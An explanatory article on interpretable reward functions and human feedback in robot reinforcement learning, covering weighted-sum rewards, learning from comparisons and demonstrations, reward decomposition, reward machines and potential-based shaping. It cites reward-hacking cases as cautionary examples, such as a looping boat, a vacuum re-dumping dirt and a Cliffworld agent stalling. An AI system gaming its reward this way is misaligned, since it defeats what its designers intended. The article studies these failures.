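# Readable reward functions and human feedback in robot reinforcement learning

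## How robots learn from rewards and from people

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to maximise the total score. Researchers have used the method for board games, video games and many kinds of robot. A robot trained this way learns behaviour that scores highly, whether or not its designers intended that behaviour.

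A readable reward function, which researchers usually call "interpretable", has terms and a calculation that a person can follow and check. Several lines of research combine readable rewards with human feedback, so that people can see what a robot is learning to aim for and correct it during training. This is appealing because people who can read the reward may find the robot easier to understand. Whether they do depends on how the reward turns into behaviour and how well the robot can work out what people want from their answers and examples.

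### States, actions and returns

At any moment, a robot is in some state. For a robot arm, this might consist of the positions and speeds of its joints and the locations of nearby objects. The robot takes an action, such as turning its elbow, and enters a new state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines the reward function as a rule that takes a state and an action and returns a single number.

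The policy is the trained rule by which the robot chooses its actions. It may set one action for each state or give each possible action a probability. One attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and the sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return. Many algorithms discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Nearly all real robot tasks have many possible states, so the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell how the robot will behave by reading the numbers inside the network.

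Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that people have to choose the states, actions and reward before any learning can start, and that a policy with a high return may still behave badly. Taylor's examples are a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that got stuck in a loop, collecting reward without finishing its task. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a machine earns high reward in a way its designers did not want. A vacuum robot that earns a point each time it picks up dirt could keep earning points by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

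### The reward as a weighted sum

The simplest readable reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of the situation, such as the distance from the gripper to a laptop, and the reward weights are the numbers that fix how much each feature counts. In the usual notation φ stands for the list of features and θ for the list of weights:

R = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

The dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results". The return of a whole trajectory is therefore the same weighted sum, computed from each feature's total over the trajectory.

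Researchers have used this form of reward for more than two decades. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that an expert, such as a driver, acts on a reward of this form, with known features and unknown weights. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) used it for a robot arm that lowers a coffee mug to a table near a seated person. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (October 2026) still used it for a coffee-carrying arm, with features for the distances to a laptop and a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays.

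A simplified version of the coffee task shows what the weights mean. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every second it takes and gets a one-time penalty of p points if it carries the coffee close to a laptop. Path A takes 10 seconds and passes close to the laptop, so its return is −10 − p. Path B takes 14 seconds and stays away from the laptop, so its return is −14.

| Penalty for closeness | Return of path A | Return of path B | Path with the higher return |
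|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −12 | −14 | A |
| 4 | −14 | −14 | a tie |
| 6 | −16 | −14 | B |

The robot switches to path B when the penalty passes 4, because B takes four seconds longer. The weights therefore set the trade-off between time and risk to the laptop. A penalty of 6 means that keeping coffee away from the laptop is worth a delay of up to six seconds, and a person can agree or disagree with that without knowing anything about neural networks.

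A weight can be interpreted only if the unit of its feature is known. The same preference gives a weight a hundred times larger when distance is measured in metres than when it is measured in centimetres. Only the ratios between weights affect the best path, so doubling every weight leaves the robot's choice unchanged. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a change of scale never changes the optimal policy.

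### Learning the weights from comparisons

Most people could watch two trajectories and say which they liked better, but few could say offhand that a laptop's safety is worth six seconds. Such a judgment between trajectories is a comparison (called a "preference" in the literature). A reward model is a reward function that a computer has learned from human feedback.

To learn from comparisons the robot needs a theory of how people answer. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for contests between pairs of any kind. Writing R(A) and R(B) for the two returns, the probability that a person prefers B is

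P(B over A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. What matters is the gap between the returns. With a penalty of 6, path B leads by 2, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. At a penalty of 4 the paths tie and the person might as well toss a coin. At a penalty of 10 the lead is 6 and the person picks B more than 99% of the time. Close calls produce mixed answers and clear cases produce consistent ones, which is roughly how people behave.

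In practice, the robot uses the model in reverse, estimating the weights from a person's answers without asking for a number. Suppose it starts out treating penalties of 2 and 6 as equally likely. A person with a penalty of 6 would choose B 88% of the time, and a person with a penalty of 2 only 12%. If the person chooses B, the probability of the higher penalty rises from 50% to 88%. A second, independent answer for B raises it to about 98%.

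*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to modern reinforcement learning. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to answer. Meanwhile, a neural network fitted a reward to their choices and a policy trained on that reward. The researchers used 700 human comparisons per task on eight simulated robot tasks. They already had a reward function for each task, but hid it from the robot and used it to grade the robot's performance. A reward function used this way, to represent what the experimenter really wants, is called the true reward. The researchers likened the fitted rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious,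 they changed the formula to assume a 10% chance of a random reply. This would lower the 88% in the coffee example to about 84% and cap the predicted probability at 95%, however large the lead.

ChatGPT later made the same method famous, with a reward model trained on human feedback about text. Christiano and colleagues' reward model was a neural network that a person could not read. But the Bradley–Terry formula does not require a network. The same human answers can train a reward function with two weights or one with two million, so a reward learned from people can in principle be readable.

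### Learning the weights from demonstrations

A person can also show the robot what to do by giving a demonstration, a trajectory in which the person performs the task, perhaps by guiding the arm by hand. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to reward. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for the case where the observed behaviour is optimal, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

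Real demonstrators wobble and take detours, so researchers usually treat them as noisily rational (also called "Boltzmann-rational"), meaning that they tend to choose trajectories with high returns but do not always choose the best one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a version in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(its return). Suppose the coffee example also has a path C, which keeps clear of the laptop and takes 15 seconds. With a penalty of 6, the returns are −16 for A, −14 for B and −15 for C. Under this model, a demonstrator would show B about 67% of the time, C about 24% and A about 9%.

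The algorithm adjusts the weights until the predicted feature totals equal the demonstrated ones. For example, if demonstrators pass close to the laptop on 9% of their trips and the current weights predict 30%, the algorithm raises the penalty for passing close to it. Many probability distributions would match the demonstrated totals, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the totals require.

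They tried it on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records. The features were 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The learned weights could be read as trade-offs measured in seconds. For example, each stretch of road between junctions added a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds, which counted against routes made of many short streets. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's real route, against 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The gain was modest, but the 22 readable weights had captured something about drivers that travel time alone missed.

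Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that comparisons and demonstrations fit the same model, in which a person chooses from a set of options with probability proportional to exp(β × return). The options are the two trajectories on the screen in a comparison, and every trajectory the person could have performed in a demonstration. Nobody writes down the second set, and the robot may get it wrong. The same model covers pushing the robot's arm or reaching for its off switch.

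The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0, the person answers at random. In the coffee comparison, the probability of choosing path B is 73% at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1, and 98% at β = 2. If the robot's β is too high, it treats mistakes as strong preferences. For example, if a clumsy demonstrator drifts past the laptop once, the robot will infer that the person cares little about laptops. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that estimating it for each kind of feedback helps.

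Some human errors are systematic rather than random. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who sees only a few steps ahead, and so walks to a nearby reward without knowing about a better one further away. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. In those simulations, using the wrong model of the person did more damage than the irrationality itself.

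A deeper difficulty is that many different weights fit the same behaviour, and better models of people do not remove it. A reward of zero everywhere is a trivial example, since every trajectory then ties for best. In a less trivial case, a robot with a penalty of 5 and a robot with a penalty of 500 both take path B. In a room where the clear path takes 30 seconds longer, however, the robot with the penalty of 5 goes past the laptop, while the other makes the detour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that two rewards may differ only in situations that no demonstration reached. A well-chosen comparison, such as between passing the laptop and waiting half a minute, can separate them, though it takes the person more mental effort.

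Demonstrations and comparisons are the forms of human input with the most settled mathematics. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) also lists scores and corrections among the common ways of teaching a robot. A person can also take over the controls during training.

### What there is to understand

"Understanding the robot" can mean several things. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and found no agreed way to classify explanations. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) sorted them by whether they covered single actions, the training process and parts of the task (including the reward), or long-term behaviour. The most useful distinction for judging readable rewards is between understanding the reward, the policy and the course of learning.

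Understanding the reward means knowing what counts as good, for example that being close to the laptop in the coffee task lowers the reward as much as six seconds of time does. Understanding the policy means knowing what the robot will do, such as which way it will go after someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table. Understanding the course of learning means knowing which experiences shaped the robot's behavior and what a person's feedback changed. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) ask for explanations during training that show both the current policy and how the human teacher's guidance has affected it.

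A person can have one kind of understanding without the others. For example, if a robot with a penalty of 6 has not yet tried path B, it will keep passing the laptop. Someone who has read the reward correctly will predict its behaviour wrongly, because the policy does not match the reward. Only the training history explains why.

Ng and Russell argue for starting from the reward because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The coffee reward takes two numbers, while a policy for the same arm may take many thousands. The two numbers also apply in a new kitchen, where a list of the old kitchen's movements would be useless. However, this claim is about defining tasks, and does not imply that a person who has the definition can foresee the robot's behaviour.

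### The argument for readable rewards

The case for readable rewards, spelled out, has four steps:

1. A useful reward can be put in readable form.
2. Putting it in that form costs little performance.
3. People can tell from the readable reward what is wrong with it, and correct it.
4. Knowing the reward lets people anticipate what the robot will do.

If all four hold, a readable reward function that people have corrected produces behaviour that people understand, with little loss of effectiveness. Each could fail even if the other three hold.

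Some goals may be impossible to write as a readable reward function. Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is hard to define a properly scrambled egg in those terms. They also used about an hour of human comparisons to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. Abbeel and Ng observed that even when the features are obvious, as in driving, people struggle to specify how to trade off the different aims.

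A readable reward function could reduce performance in two ways. A short formula may leave out things that a neural network would learn from the same feedback. A reward can also be correct but hard to learn from. On some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, robots trained on human comparisons did better than robots trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the comparisons may have produced a better-shaped reward, one that gives credit for progress along the way. If so, the most accurate and readable statement of a goal may be a poor reward for training.

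Correction may fail because people attend to only some features at once. Merker and colleagues describe a user who teaches a robot to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close it comes to the person, so the demonstrations mislead the robot about that distance. They propose that the robot identify the neglected features, ask the user for comparisons about them, and tell the user what to look at. In simulation, these questions outperformed the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few, and in a user study both the questions and the explanations improved the learned reward. Losey and colleagues found a similar problem with physical corrections. A person who pushes a robot arm to fix one thing usually shifts others as well, so a robot that learns from every aspect of the push learns things the person never intended. Their robot updated only the one feature that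 best matched the push.

A person may fail to predict what a robot will do even when the reward is right and the person understands it. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that different behaviours can be optimal for the same reward, so the reward alone may not determine what the robot does. To predict the robot's behaviour from its reward, a person also has to work out which trajectory earns the most. This takes only a subtraction when there are two paths and one laptop, but for a seven-jointed arm in a cluttered kitchen it is the same problem the robot needed training to solve.

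## What makes a reward function readable

The coffee reward is easy to read because it has only two terms and the arithmetic is simple. Rewards for working robots are longer, and researchers apply the word "interpretable" to very different things. Three checks settle most cases. Can a person:

- compute the reward for a given situation by hand,
- name what each term measures, and in what unit,
- say how changing a term would change the ranking of two trajectories?

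The coffee reward is readable because anyone can check by hand that raising the penalty for closeness from 2 to 6 puts path B ahead of path A. A neural network with two million weights is unreadable because nobody could finish the arithmetic by hand or say what a single weight stands for. Many rewards are partly readable. For example, a designer might reward a robot for speed and add a score from a neural network that rates how natural its movements look. A reader can name both terms but can compute only the speed.

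### Readable from the start or explained afterwards

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) divides work on explaining rewards into intrinsic and post hoc approaches. Intrinsic approaches build a reward that people can read, for instance from named components or, in the paper's own method, as a decision tree. Post hoc approaches explain an existing opaque reward, for instance by estimating which features affect it most.

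With an intrinsic approach, people read the same formula that the training algorithm uses. A post hoc explanation is separate from the reward and can describe it incorrectly. Jenner and Gleave point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) that a simple model fitted to a complicated reward is usually not equivalent to it. Such a model may fit the reward in every kitchen in the training data but fail in a new one.

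Jenner and Gleave give two reasons not to rely on training a robot and watching what it does instead of reading its reward function. Training can be very expensive, and if the robot behaves badly, an observer can't tell whether the reward or the training is at fault.

### Weighted sums of named features

Researchers still train legged robots on weighted sums. *Around the World* (2026) describes a 270-gram four-legged robot and lists every term of its reward with a weight and a formula. Five of the terms are:

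| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | +3.0 | how closely the speed matches the command |
| Turning speed | +1.5 | how closely the turning matches the command |
| Foot slip | −1.5 | speed of the feet while they touch the ground |
| Action rate | −1.0 | squared change in the action from one step to the next |
| Torque | −10 | sum of the squared motor torques |

A reader can name each term and, with some effort, compute it. The weights are harder to interpret. Torque has the largest weight here but is not necessarily the most important term, because the motors of a 270-gram robot produce so little torque that the squared values need a large weight to count. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) trains another four-legged robot with a torque penalty of the same form, but its weight is 0.0002, which is 50,000 times smaller.

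In *Bridge the Gap*, the reward term with the smallest weight can outweigh the main goal during a violent movement. The weights run from 10 down to 0.00000025, which applies to squared joint acceleration. If each of twelve joints accelerates at 200 radians per second squared, the squares add up to 480,000 and the penalty is 0.12. If the joints accelerate five times as hard, the penalty is 3, which is more than the maximum reward for matching the commanded speed.

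The formulas also contain numbers that matter as much as the weights. Both robots earn a speed bonus proportional to exp(−error²/σ), where a larger σ tolerates more error. The value of σ is 0.005 for the small robot and 0.25 for the robot in *Bridge the Gap*. If speeds are in metres per second, an error of 0.2 leaves the small robot with 0.03% of its full bonus and the other robot with 85%. Comparing only the weights on these bonuses, 2 and 3, would miss this difference. To read such a table properly, a person needs to know how much each term typically contributes, which depends on the weight, the formula and the usual size of the feature.

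Bewley and colleagues describe weighted sums as having "very limited expressivity". For example, a sum of "closeness to the laptop" and "fullness of the cup" cannot make closeness matter only when the cup is full, because each term contributes to the total regardless of the other. The designer has to add a feature that combines the two. The sum stays readable with a few such features but becomes hard to read with many.

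### Splitting the value of an action by term

A weighted sum gives the reward at each moment, but a good choice depends on everything that follows. Many algorithms therefore estimate the value of an action, meaning the expected return if the robot takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Because this value is a single number, it doesn't show why one action is better than another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping a separate value estimate for each term of the reward. These estimates add up to the ordinary value, and comparing them for two actions shows which terms favour each action.

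Suppose the coffee robot is in a kitchen where the clear path takes seven seconds longer than the direct one, and its reward has three more terms:

| Term | Value of clear path | Value of direct path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −17 | −10 | −7 |
| Closeness to laptop | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Closeness to person | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Tilt of the cup | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Jerky movement | −0.6 | −1 | +0.4 |
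| Total | −20.1 | −21 | +0.9 |

The robot takes the clear path by a margin of 0.9. Lowering the laptop penalty from 6 to 5 would reverse the choice.

Because a long list of differences can overwhelm people, Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a "minimal sufficient explanation". The disadvantages of the clear path add up to 7.5 points. The method adds up the path's advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed that total. Avoiding the laptop gives only 6 points, but avoiding the person as well brings the total to 8. The method then looks for the disadvantages that make both advantages necessary. Without the points for avoiding the person, the remaining 6 would be outweighed by the 7 lost on time. The explanation is therefore that avoiding the laptop and the person is worth the extra seven seconds, and it leaves out tilt and jerkiness.

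The separate estimates are consistent only if they are all based on the same future actions. An earlier method trained each estimate as if its own reward term were the only one that mattered. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it on Cliffworld, a small grid with gold, treasure and cliffs, where reaching the treasure ends the attempt. The trained agent stopped one cell below the treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. They could see why from the separate estimates. The gold estimate was based on the agent going for the gold next, and the treasure estimate was based on it going for the treasure, so waiting appeared to be worth both. Juozapaitis and colleagues' own method finds the next action with the highest total and uses that action to update every estimate. They proved that the estimates converge to the correct values when a table can hold every state. They gave no such proof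 for neural networks, though in Cliffworld the networks' errors fell almost to zero.

They also applied their method to a simulated spacecraft that earns 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing. Smaller reward terms, such as those for low speed and closeness to the landing pad, help it learn. To the researchers' surprise, these smaller terms almost entirely determined the trained policy's choices, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most. Someone reading the reward function would probably have expected the two largest numbers to dominate. In another run, they found large positive estimates for terms that could only be negative. They traced this error, which a single total would have hidden, to the training algorithm.

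Decomposition therefore adds an estimate of how much of each reward term the robot will collect, which the reward formula cannot provide. The terms have clear names, but the estimates come from a neural network that people cannot read.

Later work made the method easier to apply. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended it to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside a value estimate and which roboticists often use for continuous movements. Saulières describes a 2023 method by Rietz and colleagues that combines decomposition with a policy divided into subtasks, so that it can explain both the overall plan and single actions. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model split the code of an existing reward into named components, so the designer need not have planned for decomposition.

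In these case studies, experts found faults. *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested decomposed values on non-experts. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cites that study as evidence that decomposition helped people understand the agent's behaviour.

### Reward machines

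Some tasks have stages, and what counts as good changes from one stage to the next. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, represent such tasks as a finite automaton, a diagram with a fixed number of stages and rules for moving between them. A reward machine has:

- a set of stages, including a starting stage and usually one or more final ones,
- a list of events that the robot's software can detect,
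- a rule that gives the next stage for each stage and event,
- a rule that gives the reward in each stage.

Consider a warehouse arm that has to pass a parcel under a scanner and then put it in a bin. Its reward machine fits in a table:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scanned | scanner reads the parcel | Scanned | 0 |
| Not scanned | parcel lands in the bin | Failed (end) | 0 |
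| Not scanned | parcel hits the floor | Failed (end) | 0 |
| Scanned | parcel lands in the bin | Done (end) | 1 |
| Scanned | parcel hits the floor | Failed (end) | 0 |

If nothing on the list happens, the stage stays the same and the reward is 0. Suppose the arm picks up the parcel, moves it past the scanner too fast for it to be read and drops it in the bin. The machine is still in "Not scanned", so the drop earns 0. On the next attempt the scanner reads the parcel, the machine moves to "Scanned", and the same drop earns 1 point. The two drops can earn different rewards because the current stage records whether the parcel has been scanned. A reward based only on the positions of the arm and the parcel would be the same for both, since a scanned parcel looks exactly like an unscanned one.

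Reward machines can express sequences, loops, alternatives and safety rules. They cannot express rewards that depend on counting without limit, such as how many times the robot has visited a place. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a machine with a single stage can express any reward that depends only on the current state and action. That includes a reward computed by an opaque neural network, so the format alone does not make a reward readable. Readability also depends on how events are detected. A barcode scanner gives a clear answer, but detecting that a cup is clean might require a neural network, which anyone reading the reward function would then have to trust. Detectors also make mistakes. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) deals with this problem and uses machines with separate final stages for success and failure.

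The structure can also speed up learning. When the warehouse arm bins an unscanned parcel, an ordinary algorithm learns only that this earned nothing. An algorithm with access to the machine can also work out that the same movement would have earned 1 point in the "Scanned" stage, and so learn how to use the bin before it has scanned anything. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot with six joints that earned 1,000 points for each lap between two markers, minus a small penalty for effort. With an algorithm that used the machine's structure, the robot averaged nine laps per attempt by the end of training. A standard algorithm without that structure did no better than random movement after 30 million steps. This is evidence that a readable reward need not reduce performance, though the method needs more computation per step and the task divides neatly into stages.

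Li, Zaman and colleagues (2025) applied a reward machine to a real robot hand in *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine*. The machine's main stages are approaching an object and grasping it, and the task ends in success, failure or the object moving out of reach. During the approach, the robot is penalized for its distance from the object and for each point of contact, because touching the object early could knock it away. During the grasp, it is rewarded for contact, so a single fixed weight on contact could not work for both stages.

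The robot succeeded in 95% of 1,000 simulated grasps. Another method that rewarded only changes of stage reached 84%, and one that rewarded only progress within a stage reached 71%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because Li and colleagues also restricted the robot's movements in each stage, for example by keeping the fingers still during the approach. The real robot succeeded in 83.3% of 60 grasps.

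The grasping reward also became misleading to readers when it was used on the real robot. It has a term for balanced forces, but the real hand's sensing glove could not measure the forces and torques this term needs, so the researchers set those readings to zero. The term then equals −2 however the hand holds the object, so someone reading the reward would wrongly think that balance affected it on the real hand.

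*Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies using Logical Rules* (2021) used reward machines to specify several gaits for a simulated four-legged robot. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the machine from a plain-language description of the task and a second model criticise the draft, which a person could also check. They found the machines easy to read and modify. In most of their simulated manipulation tasks, robots trained with these machines succeeded more often than robots rewarded only for finishing.

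### The success-only reward

The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It passes all three checks if someone can define success, but it doesn't specify how the robot should do the task. Without discounting, every successful trajectory has a return of 1, including one where the robot knocks the laptop off the table.

Discounting breaks the tie in favour of the faster path. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, delivering the coffee by path A in 10 seconds is worth 0.35, and by path B in 14 seconds, 0.23. To maximise this reward, the robot should therefore take path A, which passes close to the laptop. The reward is clear, but it leaves out something the user cares about.

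A reward given only for success is also slow to learn from. A robot that starts with random movements learns nothing until it succeeds by accident. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random choices succeed about once in a trillion attempts. *RARM* (2026) notes that rewards for robot manipulation are sparse and arrive only after many steps, which forces designers to add task-specific rewards for intermediate progress. Adding such rewards is called shaping.

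A shaping term can be easy to read on its own but still change the best policy. The simulated bicycle rode in circles because its designers, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, rewarded it for riding towards a goal without penalizing it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example. Each step costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still costs 1, so the robot can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point each time.

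### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, for example a higher number for states closer to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each step by another factor of γ:

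[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and a term for the last state. That last term is zero if the designer gives final states a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks it to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. Every trajectory from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

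In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route add 3 points for a step forward and subtract 3 for a step back. A step forward and a step back then total −2 points, as they did before shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that potentials are the only form of added reward guaranteed to be safe without knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

The same result creates a difficulty for anyone reading a reward. Take a corridor with three cells, left, middle and goal, where the robot earns 1 point for entering the goal and the attempt then ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The table shows this reward and two shaped versions, with the potentials of the three cells in brackets:

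| Move | Original reward | Version X (0, 10, 0) | Version Y (0.9, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cell, bump into the wall | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Left to middle | 0 | +9 | 0 |
| Middle to left | 0 | −10 | −0.19 |
| Middle to goal | +1 | −9 | 0 |

In version X, going straight to the goal is still better than bumping into the wall forever or stepping back first. A reader might well conclude the opposite, that the designer wanted the robot to stay away from the goal, because entering it gives a reward of −9. From the left cell, going straight to the goal earns 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9, as in the original, while bumping into the wall forever earns 0. From the middle cell, entering the goal immediately earns −9, while stepping back first and then returning to enter it earns −10 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × (−9) = −9.19.

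Version Y uses the best achievable discounted return from each cell as its potential, the choice that Klassen says makes learning easy. Every correct move earns 0 and every mistake brings an immediate penalty, so the robot can learn which way to go without reaching the goal. A reader can see the right moves immediately but can no longer see the goal in the numbers. All three rewards can be computed by hand, and all three have the same best policy.

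Such oddities also arise in practice. Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote an algorithm that derives potentials from a reward machine. In their example, an agent earns 1 point for delivering coffee to an office and fails if it breaks a decoration on the way. After shaping, breaking a decoration before collecting the coffee earns 0.9 points. Delivering the coffee is still the best policy, and breaking a decoration gains nothing over standing still, which earns 0.09 per step and also comes to 0.9 in the long run. Although shaping preserves the best policy, it does not guarantee faster learning. It sped up most of their methods in grid worlds but did not help in continuous tasks.

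Potentials also let designers combine a readable goal with an unreadable training aid. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 35 million samples to judge a robot's progress from video. They add its judgements to the reward through a shaping method that preserves the best policy, and report higher success rates in simulation and on real robots. To learn the goal of such a system, a person can read the task reward and ignore the network. This is strictly true only for the best policy. If training stops before the robot reaches that policy, the network may still have influenced some of the robot's behavior.

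Designers can easily lose the guarantee by using the same measure differently. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts a direct reward, which is based on how good the current state is, with a potential-based one, which rewards improvement. A direct bonus for being near the goal can make lingering there worthwhile.

### Simplifying a reward before reading it

If many rewards have the same best policy, a person might as well read the simplest one. Jenner and Gleave use this idea in an algorithm that takes any reward function, searches through potentials for the version that scores lowest on some measure of complexity, and displays the result. The algorithm needs only the reward's outputs, so it also works on rewards represented by neural networks. One of their measures is the average absolute value of the rewards, which favours rewards close to zero almost everywhere. Another is how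 much the reward changes from one step to the next.

The algorithm was tested on a grid of 100 cells with a reward of 1 at a single goal. Adding shaping, even with random potentials, made the reward hard to read, and the algorithm recovered one close to the original.

The corridor example shows that the choice of measure matters. The absolute values of the rewards in the table add up to 1 for the original, 28 for version X and 0.28 for version Y. By this measure, the algorithm would rightly discard version X, but it would prefer version Y, in which the goal is invisible, to the original. Jenner and Gleave accept that no single measure captures readability, and suggest showing people the best result under each of several measures.

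The method did less well on learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on simulated comparisons and demonstrations in the same kind of grid, and the learned rewards were still noisy and hard to understand after simplification. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, simplification made the learned rewards much clearer, but they were still noisy. The researchers argue that the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned reward, since the algorithm removed shaping cleanly when there was no such error. If so, a noisy display is useful as a sign of error in the reward, even when nobody can read a goal from it.

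The method also relies on a definition of "equivalent" that may be too generous or too strict. It may be too generous because two rewards with the same best policy can differ in how easily a robot learns from them, so a robot trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the version a person read. It may be too strict for a robot that will only work in one environment, where the reward can be simplified further. For example, if an action there leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 for those outcomes have the same average as a reward of 1 for each. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

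### Designing rewards that are sparse and informative

In 2021, Rati Devidze and colleagues instead proposed designing a readable reward before training starts. Devidze's thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), describes their method, ExpRD, which balances making the reward sparse with making it informative. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, so people have few numbers to check, while an informative reward gives the learner useful guidance along the way.

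These aims conflict in, for example, a corridor of 100 cells. The success-only reward has a single non-zero entry, but a robot at the far end gets no guidance for 99 steps. A reward like version Y guides every step but needs a penalty for every wrong move in every cell. A compromise would reward the robot at a few waypoints, say every 20 cells, and subtract that reward if it retreats. A person could check those few numbers in a minute, and the robot would never be more than 20 steps from its next signal.

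ExpRD treats where to place rewards as an optimisation problem. Devidze tested it on two navigation tasks, where the possible places for a reward are easy to list. For a robot hand turning a screwdriver, someone would first have to decide which moments count as progress.

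## Reward trees learned from human comparisons

With ExpRD, a designer has to list in advance the places where a reward could go, but people's comparisons can supply that information instead. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) describes an algorithm that turns comparisons into a reward tree, a reward function in the form of a decision tree. Each test in the tree checks one measurement against a threshold, for example whether the cup is within 20 cm of the laptop. The answers lead to a leaf, and every situation that reaches the same leaf earns the same reward.

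A small tree with named measurements passes all three readability checks. Unlike a plain weighted sum, it can also make closeness to the laptop matter only when the cup is full, using one test for fullness and one for distance.

### Building a tree step by step

Suppose the coffee robot makes three attempts, A, B and C, of ten steps each. A person watches A and B side by side and puts the chance that B is better at 84%. The person then compares B and C, and puts the chance that C is better at 84% too.

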